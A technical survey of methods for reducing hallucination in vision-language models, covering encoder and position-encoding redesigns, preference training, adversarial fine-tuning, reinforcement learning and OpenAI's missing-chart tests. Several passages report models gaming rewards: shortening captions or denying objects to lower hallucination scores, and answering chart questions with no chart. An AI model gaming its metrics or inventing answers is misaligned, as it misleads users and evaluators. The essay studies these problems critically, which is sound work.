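A modern VLM can check almost any statement. Shi and colleagues had several models mark the hallucinated words in answers from small open VLMs. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged an F1 of 70.5% on answers from five of them, compared with 57.8% for the best probes trained on each model's internal vectors and 25.8% for the best simple uncertainty score. If its precision and recall were equal, GPT-6.1 Sol would find about seven in ten hallucinated words, and about three in ten of the words it marked would be false alarms. It was also one of the two models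 that produced the reference labels, which may have inflated its score.

Shi and colleagues also trained a 27-billion-parameter open model for the task, and it scored 70.1%. It did best on questions about printed text and counting, at about 80%, and worst on size and shape, at about 60%. A strong checker can therefore catch counting errors that a presence detector misses.

A VLM used as the checker can share the language priors of the model it checks, which is the problem a separate detector was meant to avoid. It is also far larger than the models in this test. Anyone who can afford to run GPT-6.1 Sol on every answer could ask it the original question instead, and there may be no better checker for the strongest models.

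## Changing the architecture

A developer who can retrain the model can also replace the part that fails. But every new design needs new training, so a better score may come from the training rather than the design. A fair comparison requires training both designs on the same data in the same way and decoding both identically.

Comparisons of finished models don't meet this standard. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less?*, argue that hallucination "fundamentally stems from how the model architecture is designed". They tested 16 models on pairs of pictures, each an original and a copy edited to reverse the right answer, and gave credit only when a model got both right. On pairs about objects that usually appear together, LLaVA-1.6-7B scored 61.0% and LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 34.9%. But the newer model both takes higher-resolution images and was trained on better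 instruction data, so this comparison can't show which change helped.

LLaVA-1.5 scored higher with a higher-resolution version of CLIP than with the original. Its score rose from 33.7% to 34.9% on objects that usually appear together and from 44.6% to 47.7% on look-alike objects. The published averages imply that only about 174 pairs involved look-alikes, so the second gain amounts to about five pairs. The higher-resolution version did not make the model more likely to express doubt on other questions whose answers were not in the picture, such as the name of a car's owner.

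### Several encoders instead of one

In *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) built the same kind of VLM around different encoders and compared the errors. They made about 10,000 test items from 2,000 pictures. Each item paired a true caption with one that contained a planted mistake, and an error meant the model gave the false caption the higher probability. The CLIP version was better at judging whether an object was present, and the DINOv2 version did better on colours and actions. The version with Vary, an encoder trained to read text, did better on text.

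Their own design, VisionWeaver, combines six encoders:

1. CLIP turns the picture into patch vectors and one summary vector.
2. A small network, the router, converts the summary vector into a weight for each of the other five encoders.
3. Software multiplies each encoder's vectors by its weight and adds the results to CLIP's patch vectors.
4. The projector and decoder process the sum as usual, so the number of image tokens stays at 576.

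The router doesn't receive the question, so it weights the encoders the same way whether the user asks about a colour or a road sign.

This is one of the better-controlled comparisons in the field, because every version used LLaVA's data and training recipe. The table shows results with Llama-3.2-3B as the decoder. The rates of absent objects follow from the reported precision and recall. AutoHallusion is a benchmark of pictures that conflict with what a model would predict.

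| Encoders | Real objects found | Absent objects reported | POPE accuracy | AutoHallusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 81.1% | 5.7% | 87.7% | 44.3% |
| ConvNeXt | 81.9% | 8.7% | 86.6% | 48.0% |
| Four, added | 84.6% | 5.5% | 89.6% | 47.6% |
| Five, added | 80.2% | 3.9% | 88.2% | 44.9% |
| Six, added | 82.4% | 4.4% | 89.0% | 47.6% |
| Six, VisionWeaver | 83.3% | 4.3% | 89.5% | 48.2% |

VisionWeaver beat CLIP alone on every measure, but simply adding four encoders together did about as well on POPE, so most of the gain there came from the extra encoders rather than the router. On AutoHallusion, ConvNeXt by itself nearly matched the full system. The CLIP baseline on that benchmark is also doubtful, because Wang and colleagues list 45.7% for synthetic pictures, 44.8% for real ones and 44.3% overall, and the overall score can't be lower than both of the others.

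Adding encoders didn't always help. When the researchers added DINOv2 to the four, POPE accuracy fell by 1.4 points and the AutoHallusion score by 2.7, which they take as a reason for routing. But the five-encoder version also reported fewer absent objects than any other version in the table. Its POPE accuracy fell because it missed more objects that were present, and accuracy doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of error.

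VisionWeaver raised POPE accuracy from 85.7% to 87.7% with Qwen2.5-3B as the decoder. The router's contribution to that gain is unclear because the paper lists the same four POPE figures for CLIP alone and for six encoders without routing, which looks like a copying error.

Running six encoders nearly doubled the time before the first word, from 51 to 99 milliseconds. Those 99 milliseconds are a small part of the 1.2 seconds a caption takes, but most of the time a "yes" or "no" answer takes.

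*LeVLJEPA* (2026) uses a stricter test. It freezes both the encoder and the language model and trains only a small network between them, so any difference in accuracy must come from the encoder's vectors or that network. The paper's own encoder, which learned from matching image–text pairs without the mismatched pairs that CLIP also needs, had the highest POPE accuracy with both of the language models tested. Together with the earlier swap from CLIP to SigLIP, this result is decent evidence that the encoder causes some of the errors.

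### Letting the question choose the layer

An encoder also works in layers. The early ones keep edges and positions, and the later ones mostly record what kind of thing each patch belongs to. LLaVA-1.5 passes on the vectors of a single late layer. Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *TGIF*, let the question decide. A small network turns the question's text vector into a weight w for every encoder layer, with weights that add up to one, and the projector receives

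F = Σ_l w_l F_l

where F_l holds the patch vectors of layer l. The encoder stays frozen, the number of image tokens stays the same, and an answer takes about 1% longer.

Lin and colleagues trained this on LLaVA-1.5's own data and report that average POPE accuracy rose from 81.0% to 87.9%, but the baseline is too low. Its F1 scores exactly match those that Xing, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention*, attribute to the original VCD paper, which used sampled answers. With greedy decoding, the unchanged LLaVA-1.5 reached about 85.5% in both audits of contrastive decoding, so the gain is nearer 2.4 points than 6.9. Bendre and colleagues gained 1.4 points just by adding a constant to the "yes" margin.

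An ablation on the adversarial questions is more informative, because it includes versions that always use the same layers:

| Encoder layers | Real objects found | Absent objects reported | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 63.2% | 2.4% | 80.4% |
| Middle | 72.5% | 4.5% | 84.0% |
| Late | 89.9% | 22.5% | 83.7% |
| All, equally weighted | 70.7% | 3.2% | 83.8% |
| Chosen by the question | 83.2% | 11.2% | 86.0% |

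The late-layer version comes closest to a control for retraining, because LLaVA-1.5 also uses a late layer. Its accuracy of 83.7% is 4.7 points above the published baseline and nearly the same as Yin, Si and Wang measured for the original model with greedy decoding. That leaves 2.3 points of the gain to attribute to the choice of layers.

TGIF gains those points by finding more of the real objects, not by hallucinating less. In the audit by Yin, Si and Wang, the original model with greedy decoding reported 9.0% of the absent objects, while TGIF reported 11.2%. A developer who mainly wants to avoid false objects should apparently give the decoder the middle layers, or an equal mixture, and accept that it will miss more real ones. Layer depth clearly affects this trade-off, but most developers choose it once and don't revisit it.

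TGIF helped less with other errors. On yes/no questions about relations, the 7B model improved from 61.0% to 63.0%, but on the spatial ones it stayed between 53% and 57%, not far above chance. The 13B model improved much more, from 64.5% to 75.4%, although it got worse at comparing objects in real photographs. On HallusionBench, the 7B model scored 49.9%, where random answers score 46.0%. A version of the router that also received a summary of the picture reached 57.3% there, but scored about a point lower on POPE.

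### The distance between the picture and the question

A decoder has to know the order of its tokens. Most use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates each token's vectors by an angle that grows with its position. Attention compares a query vector q from one token with a key vector k from another, and after the rotation R the score depends on how far apart they are:

score = qᵢᵀ R(j − i) kⱼ / √d

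where d is the length of the vectors. The score tends to shrink as the distance grows. That suits text, where nearby words usually matter most. But LLaVA-1.5 numbers its 576 patches row by row, which puts the bottom right corner of the picture next to the question and the top left corner 576 places away from it.

To test whether this matters, Xing and colleagues trained one model with the usual numbering and another with the numbering reversed. They pasted cut-out objects at different positions on a template and asked each model whether the object was there. The usual model gave 1,013 correct answers with the object in the top left corner and more than 1,550 at several positions in the lower part. The reversed model did better in the upper part and worst in the bottom right corner. Since the models differed only in the numbering, this is unusually good evidence that a design choice causes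 errors. However, the object was always present, so every wrong answer was a missed object rather than a hallucinated one.

One remedy, concentric causal attention (CCA), numbers the patches in 12 square rings from the edge to the centre. All patches in a ring share a number, so no patch is more than 12 places from the start of the question. CCA also changes which patches can attend to which, so that patches in the centre use information from those around them. The model has to go through both training stages again, on the same data.

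CCA's POPE accuracy of 86.9% also looks better than it should next to the borrowed sampling baseline of 81.4%. But the gain that remains is of the right kind. The figures below compare it with greedy decoding of the original model, as Yin, Si and Wang measured it:

| POPE version | Real objects found: original | CCA | Absent objects reported: original | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.3% | 77.7% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
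| Popular | 76.2% | 77.7% | 4.6% | 3.9% |
| Adversarial | 76.2% | 77.7% | 9.0% | 6.3% |

CCA found slightly more real objects and reported fewer absent ones on every version. A shift towards answering "yes" or "no" can't produce both improvements. The figures come from two laboratories, so the smaller differences may mean nothing. For captions, Xing and colleagues ran their own baseline with greedy decoding, and CCA lowered CHAIR-S from 46.2% to 43.0% with the same caption length and coverage of real objects. On 500 pictures, that is 16 fewer captions with absent objects, which could be chance. With beam search, the difference was only four captions.

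Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MCA-LLaVA*, number the patches by their horizontal plus vertical distance from the nearest corner. This lowered CHAIR-S from 47.0% to 38.0% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, again with equal coverage and nearly equal length, and from 44.0% to 37.2% for the 13B version. For InternVL-7B, it fell only from 45.8% to 44.9%. They also report a gain of 6.7 points on POPE, to 86.5%, but their greedy baseline of 79.8% is far below what others measured, and their beam search baseline scored 86.0%.

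The retrained variants in this study help test whether long distances explain the hallucination. Reversing the row-by-row order gave a CHAIR-S of 48.1%, so retraining with a new order doesn't help by itself. Another layout used 12 position numbers, as CCA does, but scored 52.4%, worse than the original. If long distances were the whole problem, that layout should have helped too. How the numbering follows the shape of the picture seems to matter at least as much as distance.

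A design fault can sometimes be corrected without changing the design. *Seeing Far and Clearly* (2025) also attributes hallucination to the decay of attention with distance, but it adjusts the attention during decoding and doesn't change the weights. Lin and colleagues list its POPE accuracy as 86.1%, close to CCA's. They also list an F1 of 80.4%, which is impossible at that accuracy when half the correct answers are "yes", so the comparison needs repeating. Newer models may have less of the problem, since Qwen2-VL already replaced the single running position number with separate positions for height and width.

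### Noise in the projector

The projector can also learn a poor mapping from images to words. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Adaptively Constraining Information Flow*, Bai, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared the projected image vectors with the decoder's word vectors. When a fine-tuned MiniGPT-4 hallucinated in a caption, the image vectors were often extremely similar to the vectors of a few words and unlike the rest. They call this overconfidence in irrelevant features. They don't say how often accurate captions show the same pattern, so fine-tuning might produce it whether or not the model hallucinates.

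Their method, AdaVIB, adds random noise to the projector's output during training:

z = μ(v) + Σ(v) ⊙ ε

Here v is the encoder's output, μ is the ordinary projection, ε is random noise, and Σ sets the strength of the noise separately for each number in the vector. The training loss is the usual one plus β times a penalty, which grows as the noisy vectors move away from a fixed random distribution. The projector can lower the penalty by passing on less information about the picture, so it should keep only what helps predict the caption. AdaVIB raises β when the similarities are concentrated on few words. It multiplies β by 2.3 when their entropy is a tenth of its maximum, and by 0.7 when their entropy is half the maximum.

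Bai and colleagues trained only the projector, on 5,000 image–text pairs, which took about 40 minutes on one graphics card. They also did what few others do and tried the same training without their method:

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.8% | 10.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 26.7% | 7.2% |
| Fine-tuning with dropout | 22.7% | 6.2% |
| AdaVIB | 18.4% | 5.5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for 21 of the 29 points by which CHAIR-S fell. Dropout, a standard technique that sets randomly chosen numbers in the vectors to zero during training, accounts for another four, and AdaVIB's particular kind of noise accounts for the last four.

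Even the large drop from fine-tuning may be due to shorter captions, because the paper reports neither caption length nor coverage. The rough formula from the discussion of markers suggests that the captions named 5.7 objects before training, 4.2 after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.6 with AdaVIB. Sandhu and colleagues got a drop as large as fine-tuning's just by shortening the captions of an unchanged LLaVA-1.5. On POPE, where caption length doesn't matter, AdaVIB beat ordinary fine-tuning by only 1.4 to 2.0 points. Its 78.0% on the adversarial version is below the 83.6% that Yin, Si and Wang measured for the original model.

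AdaVIB also barely changes the architecture. Developers switch the noise off after training, which leaves a projector that maps each image to one set of vectors, as before. AdaVIB's results are therefore better evidence about changing the training than about changing the architecture.

### Models without a pretrained encoder

The most radical change is to drop the separately trained encoder, as in Fuyu-8B, and train one network on images and text together. If hallucination comes from joining two already trained models, this change should reduce it.

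There is still no good evidence that a unified design, with no separate visual encoder, reduces hallucination. The controlled comparisons mostly measure training loss, and they don't favour the unified design at the sizes tested. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of model at 11 sizes, up to 44 billion parameters, on the same data and with the same number of image tokens. At the largest compute budget they fitted, the models without an encoder needed about 1.6 times as much computation to reach the same loss on image–text data. The gap shrinks with scale, and they predict that it closes near 6 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, roughly a thousandth of what a recent flagship model uses. But it closes first on science questions, which depend mostly on language, and much later on text in images and on captions, where most object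 hallucinations occur.

Early in training, such models can improve while largely ignoring the image. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, the loss fell slowly for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Around that drop, the share of attention going to the image in one middle layer rose from 22% to 65%. The researchers suggest that the decoder ignores the image vectors until they become useful, and that the vectors improve slowly because the decoder ignores them. Using a pretrained encoder avoids this stage.

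*What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) measured the same neglect directly. On pictures of documents, the loss of a small model without a visual encoder fell from 2.35 to 1.52 nats (a unit of information, about 1.44 bits) during training. Replacing the picture with a uniform one never raised the loss by more than 0.11 nats. Nearly all the improvement was therefore in the language prior, and a model at that stage would presumably hallucinate freely. The neglect isn't permanent, because large public models without an encoder, including Gemma 4 12B, depended far more on the picture's layout.

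Models with equal losses can also differ in how well they use the image. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026), two models of 1.7 billion parameters reached the same average loss, but the one with an encoder scored 4.8 points higher on benchmarks. The ranking also depends on the setup. When the researchers used the images' original web captions and trained the encoder much more slowly, the model without an encoder had the lower caption loss. That helps explain why *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) found the two designs about equal when both were trained from scratch. To settle whether joint training reduces hallucination, someone would have to train matched models well past the sudden drop and count false objects at equal recall.

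### Which errors the new designs removed

Architecture is a cause of visual errors, as the reversed patch order shows most clearly, but it is much harder to defend as the main cause. Where a redesign reduced false objects without obviously shortening the captions, the reduction was between a tenth and a third: about 11% for CCA's captions, 21% for MCA-LLaVA's, 25% for VisionWeaver on POPE and 30% for CCA on the adversarial questions. This fits the earlier finding that most of the attribute errors in two models occurred even though the evidence had reached the decoder. A better encoder does little when the decoder already has the evidence and doesn't use it.

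The designs often reduced missed objects more than invented ones, and there is much less evidence on attributes and relations. CCA raised the counting score on MME, another benchmark, from 125 to 148 out of 200, but TGIF barely changed the 7B model's answers about relations.

Redesign also did not clearly beat methods that need no retraining. MCA-LLaVA lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S to 38.0%, and CRoPS, a decoding method, lowered it to 39.5% with the original weights. CRoPS triples the time needed to generate each caption, while MCA-LLaVA's new patch order requires one full round of training but adds almost no time afterwards. For a company that is about to train a model anyway, the new patch order is the more efficient choice, provided that it still helps on a current model. The small gain on InternVL is a reason to test that first.

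## Training the model to stay with the image

A developer can also keep the architecture and change what the model learns. Some of the earlier evidence favours this approach. Fu and colleagues gained more from training the decoder than from better prompts, and Ahmed and colleagues lost fewer correct answers through training than through an outside check. But training can improve a hallucination score by making the model write less or deny more often that something is in the image. A useful method has to reduce false statements without making the model leave out what is there or lose its other abilities.

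### Learning from a good and a bad answer

Early work of this kind changed the training data. LRV-Instruction (2023) added misleading instructions to the fine-tuning examples, so that models would learn not to go along with them. RLHF-V (2023) used human corrections of the hallucinated parts of a model's answers. Each correction gives a pair of answers to the same question, one grounded in the image and one not, and many later methods train on such pairs.

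The usual technique is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 for text models. Let x be the picture and the question, y_w the grounded answer ("The bird is an eagle") and y_l the hallucinated one ("The bird is a parrot"). DPO keeps a frozen copy of the original model as a reference and measures how far training has moved the probability of each answer:

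r_w = log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] and r_l = log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]

Here π is the model in training and π_ref the frozen copy. The loss for the pair is

L = −log σ(β(r_w − r_l)), with σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

where β is a constant, often 0.1. Differentiating gives

∇L = −β σ(−β(r_w − r_l)) × [∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x)]

Training moves the weights against this gradient, making the grounded answer more probable relative to the hallucinated one. The factor in front scales each step. At the start, both log-ratios are zero and σ is 0.5. With β at 0.1, σ falls to 0.12 once the difference between the log-ratios reaches 20, so pairs the model has already learned have much less effect.

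Both answers in the example begin with "The bird is". Those words contribute equally to both terms and cancel, so the training acts where the answers start to differ. This is an advantage over ordinary fine-tuning on the good answer, which mostly trains the model on words it would have written anyway.

The loss has two weaknesses. It depends only on the difference between r_w and r_l, so it can fall while both answers become less probable. It also doesn't depend on why the preferred answer is better, so the model can lower the loss without using the image more. For example, if the preferred answers are usually shorter, the model can write less, and if they usually deny that something is there, it can deny more.

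### Questions that assume an absent object

A user who asks "What colour is the chair?" implies that there is a chair. *When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) introduces HalluScope, a test designed to separate the effect of such wording from other causes of hallucination. For a picture of a baseball game, the first three questions are whether the image contains a baseball bat (present), a statue (absent and unrelated) or a baseball cap (absent but likely). The fourth is what logo appears on the batter's cap, and a model passes if its answer doesn't treat the cap as real.

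When asked directly whether the likely but absent object was in the picture, LLaVA-1.5 said no 58.5% of the time, but it rejected only 5.9% of the questions that assumed the object was there. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the figures were 85.3% and 58.0%. Both kinds of question used the same picture and object, so the difference comes from how the question was asked.

Khayatan and colleagues also conclude that vision is rarely the problem, because the models did well on present and unrelated objects. That conclusion is less secure, because a likely object can also be harder to rule out by sight. For example, a batting helmet looks far more like a cap than like a statue.

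Their remedy, HalluVL-DPO, works as follows:

1. An image generator makes about 27,000 pictures from captions, with instructions to leave out certain likely objects, and a detector checks the result.
2. The VLM answers questions about each picture with a hint added to the prompt. A correct hint usually produces the grounded answer and a false hint the hallucinated one.
3. GPT-5-mini rates how much the two answers differ in meaning, from 1 to 3. Pairs that disagree about whether an object is there get the highest weight.
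4. DPO trains the decoder on 20,000 of these pairs. The vision encoder is left alone.

CP-Bench, a separate test, has questions with false premises and questions with true ones, so it also shows how often a model denies something real. The figures below are for the weighted version of the method, in percent:

| Model | False premises rejected, HalluScope | False premises rejected, CP-Bench | True premises accepted, CP-Bench | CHAIR-S |
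|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 5.9 | 0.5 | 100 | 53.0 |
| after training | 84.7 | 73.5 | 72.4 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 58.0 | 19.2 | 88.0 | 37.8 |
| after training | 82.8 | 75.0 | 69.6 | 19.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.4 | 28.8 | 81.8 | 28.6 |
| after training | 75.3 | 52.4 | 75.9 | 24.9 |

Training made the models much better at rejecting false premises, but also more cautious. When asked about objects that were in the image, Qwen2-VL wrongly denied they were there or declined to answer three times in ten, up from about one in eight before training.

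A measure from signal detection theory can separate better judgement from greater caution. Let H be the share of present objects that a model reports and F the share of absent ones. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z turns a share into the matching point on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If the model's evidence follows bell curves of equal width for present and absent objects, a model that merely becomes readier to answer "no" keeps the same d′.

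On the CP-Bench questions, Qwen2-VL's d′ rose from 0.3 to 1.2, so it did get better at telling true premises from false ones. LLaVA-1.5's improvement is also real, because it accepted almost every premise before training.

The direct yes/no questions give a different result. LLaVA-1.5 correctly denied 81.3% of likely but absent objects, up from 58.5%, but the share of present objects it recognised fell from 94.9% to 84.3%. Its d′ hardly changed, from 1.8 to 1.9. Qwen2-VL's answers barely changed. So the training taught both models to check a premise before answering, but had little effect on how well they recognise objects, as one would expect from a method that changes how the decoder uses the encoder's output and leaves the encoder alone.

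Part of the drop in CHAIR-S comes from captions that describe less. For Qwen2-VL, when only one side of a pair was given a hint, the preferred descriptions had 95 tokens and the rejected ones had 185. When Khayatan and colleagues trained on such descriptions alone, the captions shrank by more than 70%. Two other ways of making pairs, with nearly equal lengths, supply two thirds of the descriptions in the final mixture, but its preferred descriptions should still be about a fifth shorter on average than the rejected ones. The rough formula from the discussion of markers suggests that the number of objects named in Qwen2-VL's captions fell from about seven to about four. For LLaVA-1.5, the share of named objects that were absent fell from 13.9% to 4.0%, far more than Sandhu and colleagues achieved by shortening captions, so most of that gain probably does not come from shortening.

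The Qwen models kept their other abilities, but LLaVA-1.5's score on the perception part of MME fell by 12%, from 1,493 to 1,315, and the model lost two or three points on two other general tests.

The benefits are also narrow. SENTINEL, another DPO method, cut LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S to 9.0%, but the trained model rejected only 4.8% of HalluScope's false premises. When Khayatan and colleagues removed one kind of pair from their own data, performance dropped mainly on tests with similar questions. The exception was a set of pairs in which GPT-5-mini had changed an attribute in the correct answer, such as the colour of the lights on a building, and removing these lowered performance on every test.

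General improvements in newer models may provide some of the same benefit as HalluVL-DPO. Qwen3-VL rejected 81.6% of the false premises without it, almost as many as Qwen2-VL did with it.

### Training on pairs of pictures

Xu and colleagues argue that faulty visual features cause many wrong yes/no answers. Their method, adversarial contrastive fine-tuning (ACFT), compares two pictures for the same text, whereas DPO compares two answers to the same picture. ACFT builds on their finding that a tiny change to the pixels can flip the model's answer.

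For a picture that the model answers correctly, software repeatedly nudges every pixel in the direction that makes the wrong answer more probable, within a fixed limit, until the answer flips. The original and the altered copy look almost the same, so the difference between them is concentrated on whatever misled the model. If s⁺ is the similarity between the text's vector and the original picture's vector, and s⁻ the similarity for the altered copy, the loss simplifies to

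ℓ = −log σ((s⁺ − s⁻)/τ)

where τ is a constant. This has the same form as the DPO loss, with pictures in place of answers. Xu and colleagues add the ordinary language-modelling loss so that the model doesn't forget how to write, and train on about 3,000 COCO images.

These are results for the adversarial version of POPE. The rates of absent objects and d′ follow from the reported precision and recall:

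| Model | Real objects found | Absent objects reported | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 91.1% | 35.3% | 77.9% | 1.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, same data | 90.6% | 31.3% | 79.7% | 1.8 |
| OPA-DPO | 69.7% | 4.1% | 82.7% | 2.3 |
| ACFT | 90.5% | 22.3% | 84.1% | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77.8% | 5.0% | 86.4% | 2.4 |
| ACFT | 85.2% | 9.8% | 87.7% | 2.3 |

LLaVA-1.5 found the same share of real objects with ACFT as with ordinary fine-tuning, but it reported far fewer absent ones. The model therefore learned something from the altered pictures that it did not learn from the same data alone. On the random version, the two methods performed equally well.

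The baseline is weak, however. In the audit by Yin, Si and Wang, the original LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding also had a d′ of 2.1 on this version of the test. A different prompt or decoding rule might therefore achieve as much as the training.

ACFT nearly doubled the share of absent objects that Qwen2.5-VL reported as present. Accuracy rose because the model also found more of the real ones. Its d′ stayed at 2.7 on the popular version and 3.1 on the random version. A simple shift towards "yes" would produce the same pattern, and Bendre and colleagues got a similar effect by adding a constant to the "yes" margin.

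OPA-DPO, a preference method, shows the opposite bias. It separated present from absent objects better than ACFT did, but it answered "no" so often that it missed three in ten of the objects that were present and scored lower on accuracy. The bias was stronger in CHiP-DPO, another variant, which answered "yes" to only 33.4% of the questions across all of MME where "yes" was correct.

ACFT did not damage general ability in this way. Accuracy on MME rose slightly for all three models tested, though Qwen2.5-VL became more cautious on MME and less cautious on POPE. The training did little to reduce hallucination in captions, with LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S falling only from 50.8% to 49.4%.

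The choice of pairs strongly affects accuracy. When Xu and colleagues replaced the altered copies with unrelated pictures, accuracy on the adversarial questions fell to 48.3%, far below that of the model without this training. This control may have been unstable, since the model also scored lower on the random version of the questions than on the popular version, which is normally harder.

### Rewarding the model's own captions

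DPO usually trains on a fixed set of answers, which may not contain the mistakes the model makes later in training. Reinforcement learning avoids this by having the model write new answers as it goes. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form, the model writes several answers to each question and software gives each one a reward r. Its advantage is

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

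over the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so.

When a caption's reward is below average, ordinary GRPO makes every word in it less probable. If the caption mentions a real eagle and an invented boat, "eagle" is penalized along with "boat". *SARGO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to treat words differently depending on whether the picture supports them. The model computes the probability of each word in its caption twice, once normally and once with the picture's annotations and reference captions in the prompt. If the added information makes a word more probable, the picture probably supports it. Supported words are then reinforced more in a good caption and penalized less in a bad one. SARGO applies these weights only when the overall reward and a separate hallucination score are both better than average or both worse.

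The reward penalises objects in the caption that are absent from the image's annotations. To keep the model from scoring well by simply saying less, it also compares the caption with one that the original model wrote for the same picture, and penalises any loss of real objects, heavy repetition, and a length below 35% of the original.

Li and colleagues trained three recent models on 10,000 pictures and tested them with greedy decoding. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the results in percent were:

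| Training | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | Real objects named | Coverage on AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 10.3 | 75.7 | 74.2 |
| OPA-DPO | 44.3 | 8.7 | 71.5 | 66.6 |
| Same reward, ordinary GRPO | 45.3 | 10.3 | 75.3 | 71.5 |
| SARGO | 34.7 | 5.8 | 75.9 | 76.2 |
| SARGO without length and repetition check | 11.0 | 3.0 | 72.7 | 58.0 |
| SARGO without coverage reward | 30.7 | 5.4 | 68.3 | 62.3 |

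SARGO nearly halved the share of named objects that were not in the image, and the captions covered slightly more of the objects that were. Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma3-4B improved by similar amounts, again with no loss of coverage. This is the strongest result for a training method here, because the models are recent, the baseline is greedy decoding, and the gain did not come from leaving out objects that were present.

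In the fifth row, without the check on length and repetition, the model learned to write extremely short answers, and CHAIR-S fell to 11.0%. Judged by that score alone, this version would appear to beat SARGO by a wide margin.

Other abilities did not decline. Both Qwen models scored slightly higher on MME and more than a point higher on MMStar, another general benchmark. Li and colleagues did not run these two tests on Gemma.

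The reward counts objects in much the same way as CHAIR does, so the model is trained on nearly the same measure used to test it, which is a reason for caution. A separate evaluation, in which GPT-4 judged every sentence, suggests that the benefit extends beyond that measure. The share of hallucinated sentences fell from 34.5% to 13.7% for Qwen3-VL-4B and from 24.8% to 17.8% for Gemma. But the reward depends on annotated object categories, so, like CHAIR, it can miss an eagle described as a parrot.

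### The missing charts

Widely used products offer evidence on a larger scale, although with fewer controls. OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, and counted how often its models answered anyway. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports that o3, the previous reasoning model, answered 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 answered 9% of the time. This large drop between generations shows that a developer can change this behaviour in a deployed model.

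The cause is harder to isolate. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training GPT-5 on tasks it could not complete, including questions about missing images, and rewarding it for admitting this. This training is the most likely explanation, but GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways, and OpenAI did not publish a version without it. The test also closely resembles the training. It measures whether a model detects that a chart is missing, which doesn't require it to read a chart correctly. OpenAI also did not report how often GPT-5 declined to answer when the chart was present.

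The improvement did not last. Four months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) listed rates of 34.1% for GPT-5.1 and 88.8% for GPT-5.2 on the same kind of test. OpenAI traced part of the increase to prompts with strict format rules, such as "Only output an integer", which GPT-5.2 followed even when it had nothing to base the integer on. With looser rules, GPT-5.2's rate was 54%, still well above GPT-5.1's. Over the same period, the share of ordinary ChatGPT traffic in which OpenAI's monitors found deceptive answers fell from 7.7% to 1.6%. So a new version can become more honest in general and still lose a specific behavior that earlier training had produced.

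### Better scores from blank pictures

Many developers now use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning about pictures, especially in mathematics. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, tested whether the pictures matter to this training. They trained Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO on about 2,100 problems from Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. In some runs they replaced every diagram with a blank image or a random diagram from the same set. In another they kept the diagrams but removed the conditions and the question from the text.

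They then tested all the models on four benchmarks of visual mathematics with the correct pictures. The average scores, in percent, were:

| Training input | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 39.7 | 50.9 |
| Correct diagrams | 44.7 | 53.5 |
| Blank images | 42.3 | 53.1 |
| Random images | 42.4 | 54.2 |
| Correct diagrams, text removed | 42.3 | 53.5 |

Training on blank images produced half of the usual gain for the smaller model and most of it for the larger one. The 7B model scored 0.7 points higher after training on random images than on correct diagrams, but that lead is too small to suggest that wrong pictures are better. The pattern held with other training data. On CLEVR, a set of questions about simple arranged shapes, the 7B model reached 51.9% after training with the pictures and 52.4% with blanks.

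These models still used pictures. When Zhang and colleagues blanked the images at test time, the 7B model trained on blank images fell from 53.1% to 31.5%, about as much as the others did. The training mostly improved the model's reasoning after it has read the diagram.

Normal training was similar in this respect. It raised the 7B model's accuracy by 2.6 points with the pictures and by 1.5 points without them, so the model got more than half of the improvement even when it received no picture. On MathVerse, one of the four benchmarks, accuracy rose by 5.0 points on problems that give most of the information in the text and by 1.7 points on problems that give most of it in the diagram.

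### Why a reward for the final answer allows this

In these experiments the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct and on the format of the response. If a problem asks for an angle and the diagram is blank, the model may invent a right angle, calculate from it and get the correct number. It then receives the full reward, and training reinforces the whole response, including the invented right angle.

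Such luck is common enough to learn from. The 7B model started with 9.7% correct on Geometry3K with blank images. With five attempts per problem, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.097)⁵ ≈ 40%

if every attempt is independent and every problem equally hard. Real successes cluster on the easier problems, so the true share is lower. When one attempt in five succeeds, the mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4, which gives the correct response an advantage of +2 and each wrong one −0.5. A rare success therefore has a strong effect.

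Zhang and colleagues suggest that some of the lucky responses contain sound reasoning, and that the model learns from that reasoning. Their results fit this explanation. Training on blanks did not make the models noticeably better at blank problems than normal training did, so they were not simply learning to guess. This may be harmless for mathematics, but it means that a rising score on visual questions is no evidence that a model has become more faithful to the picture.

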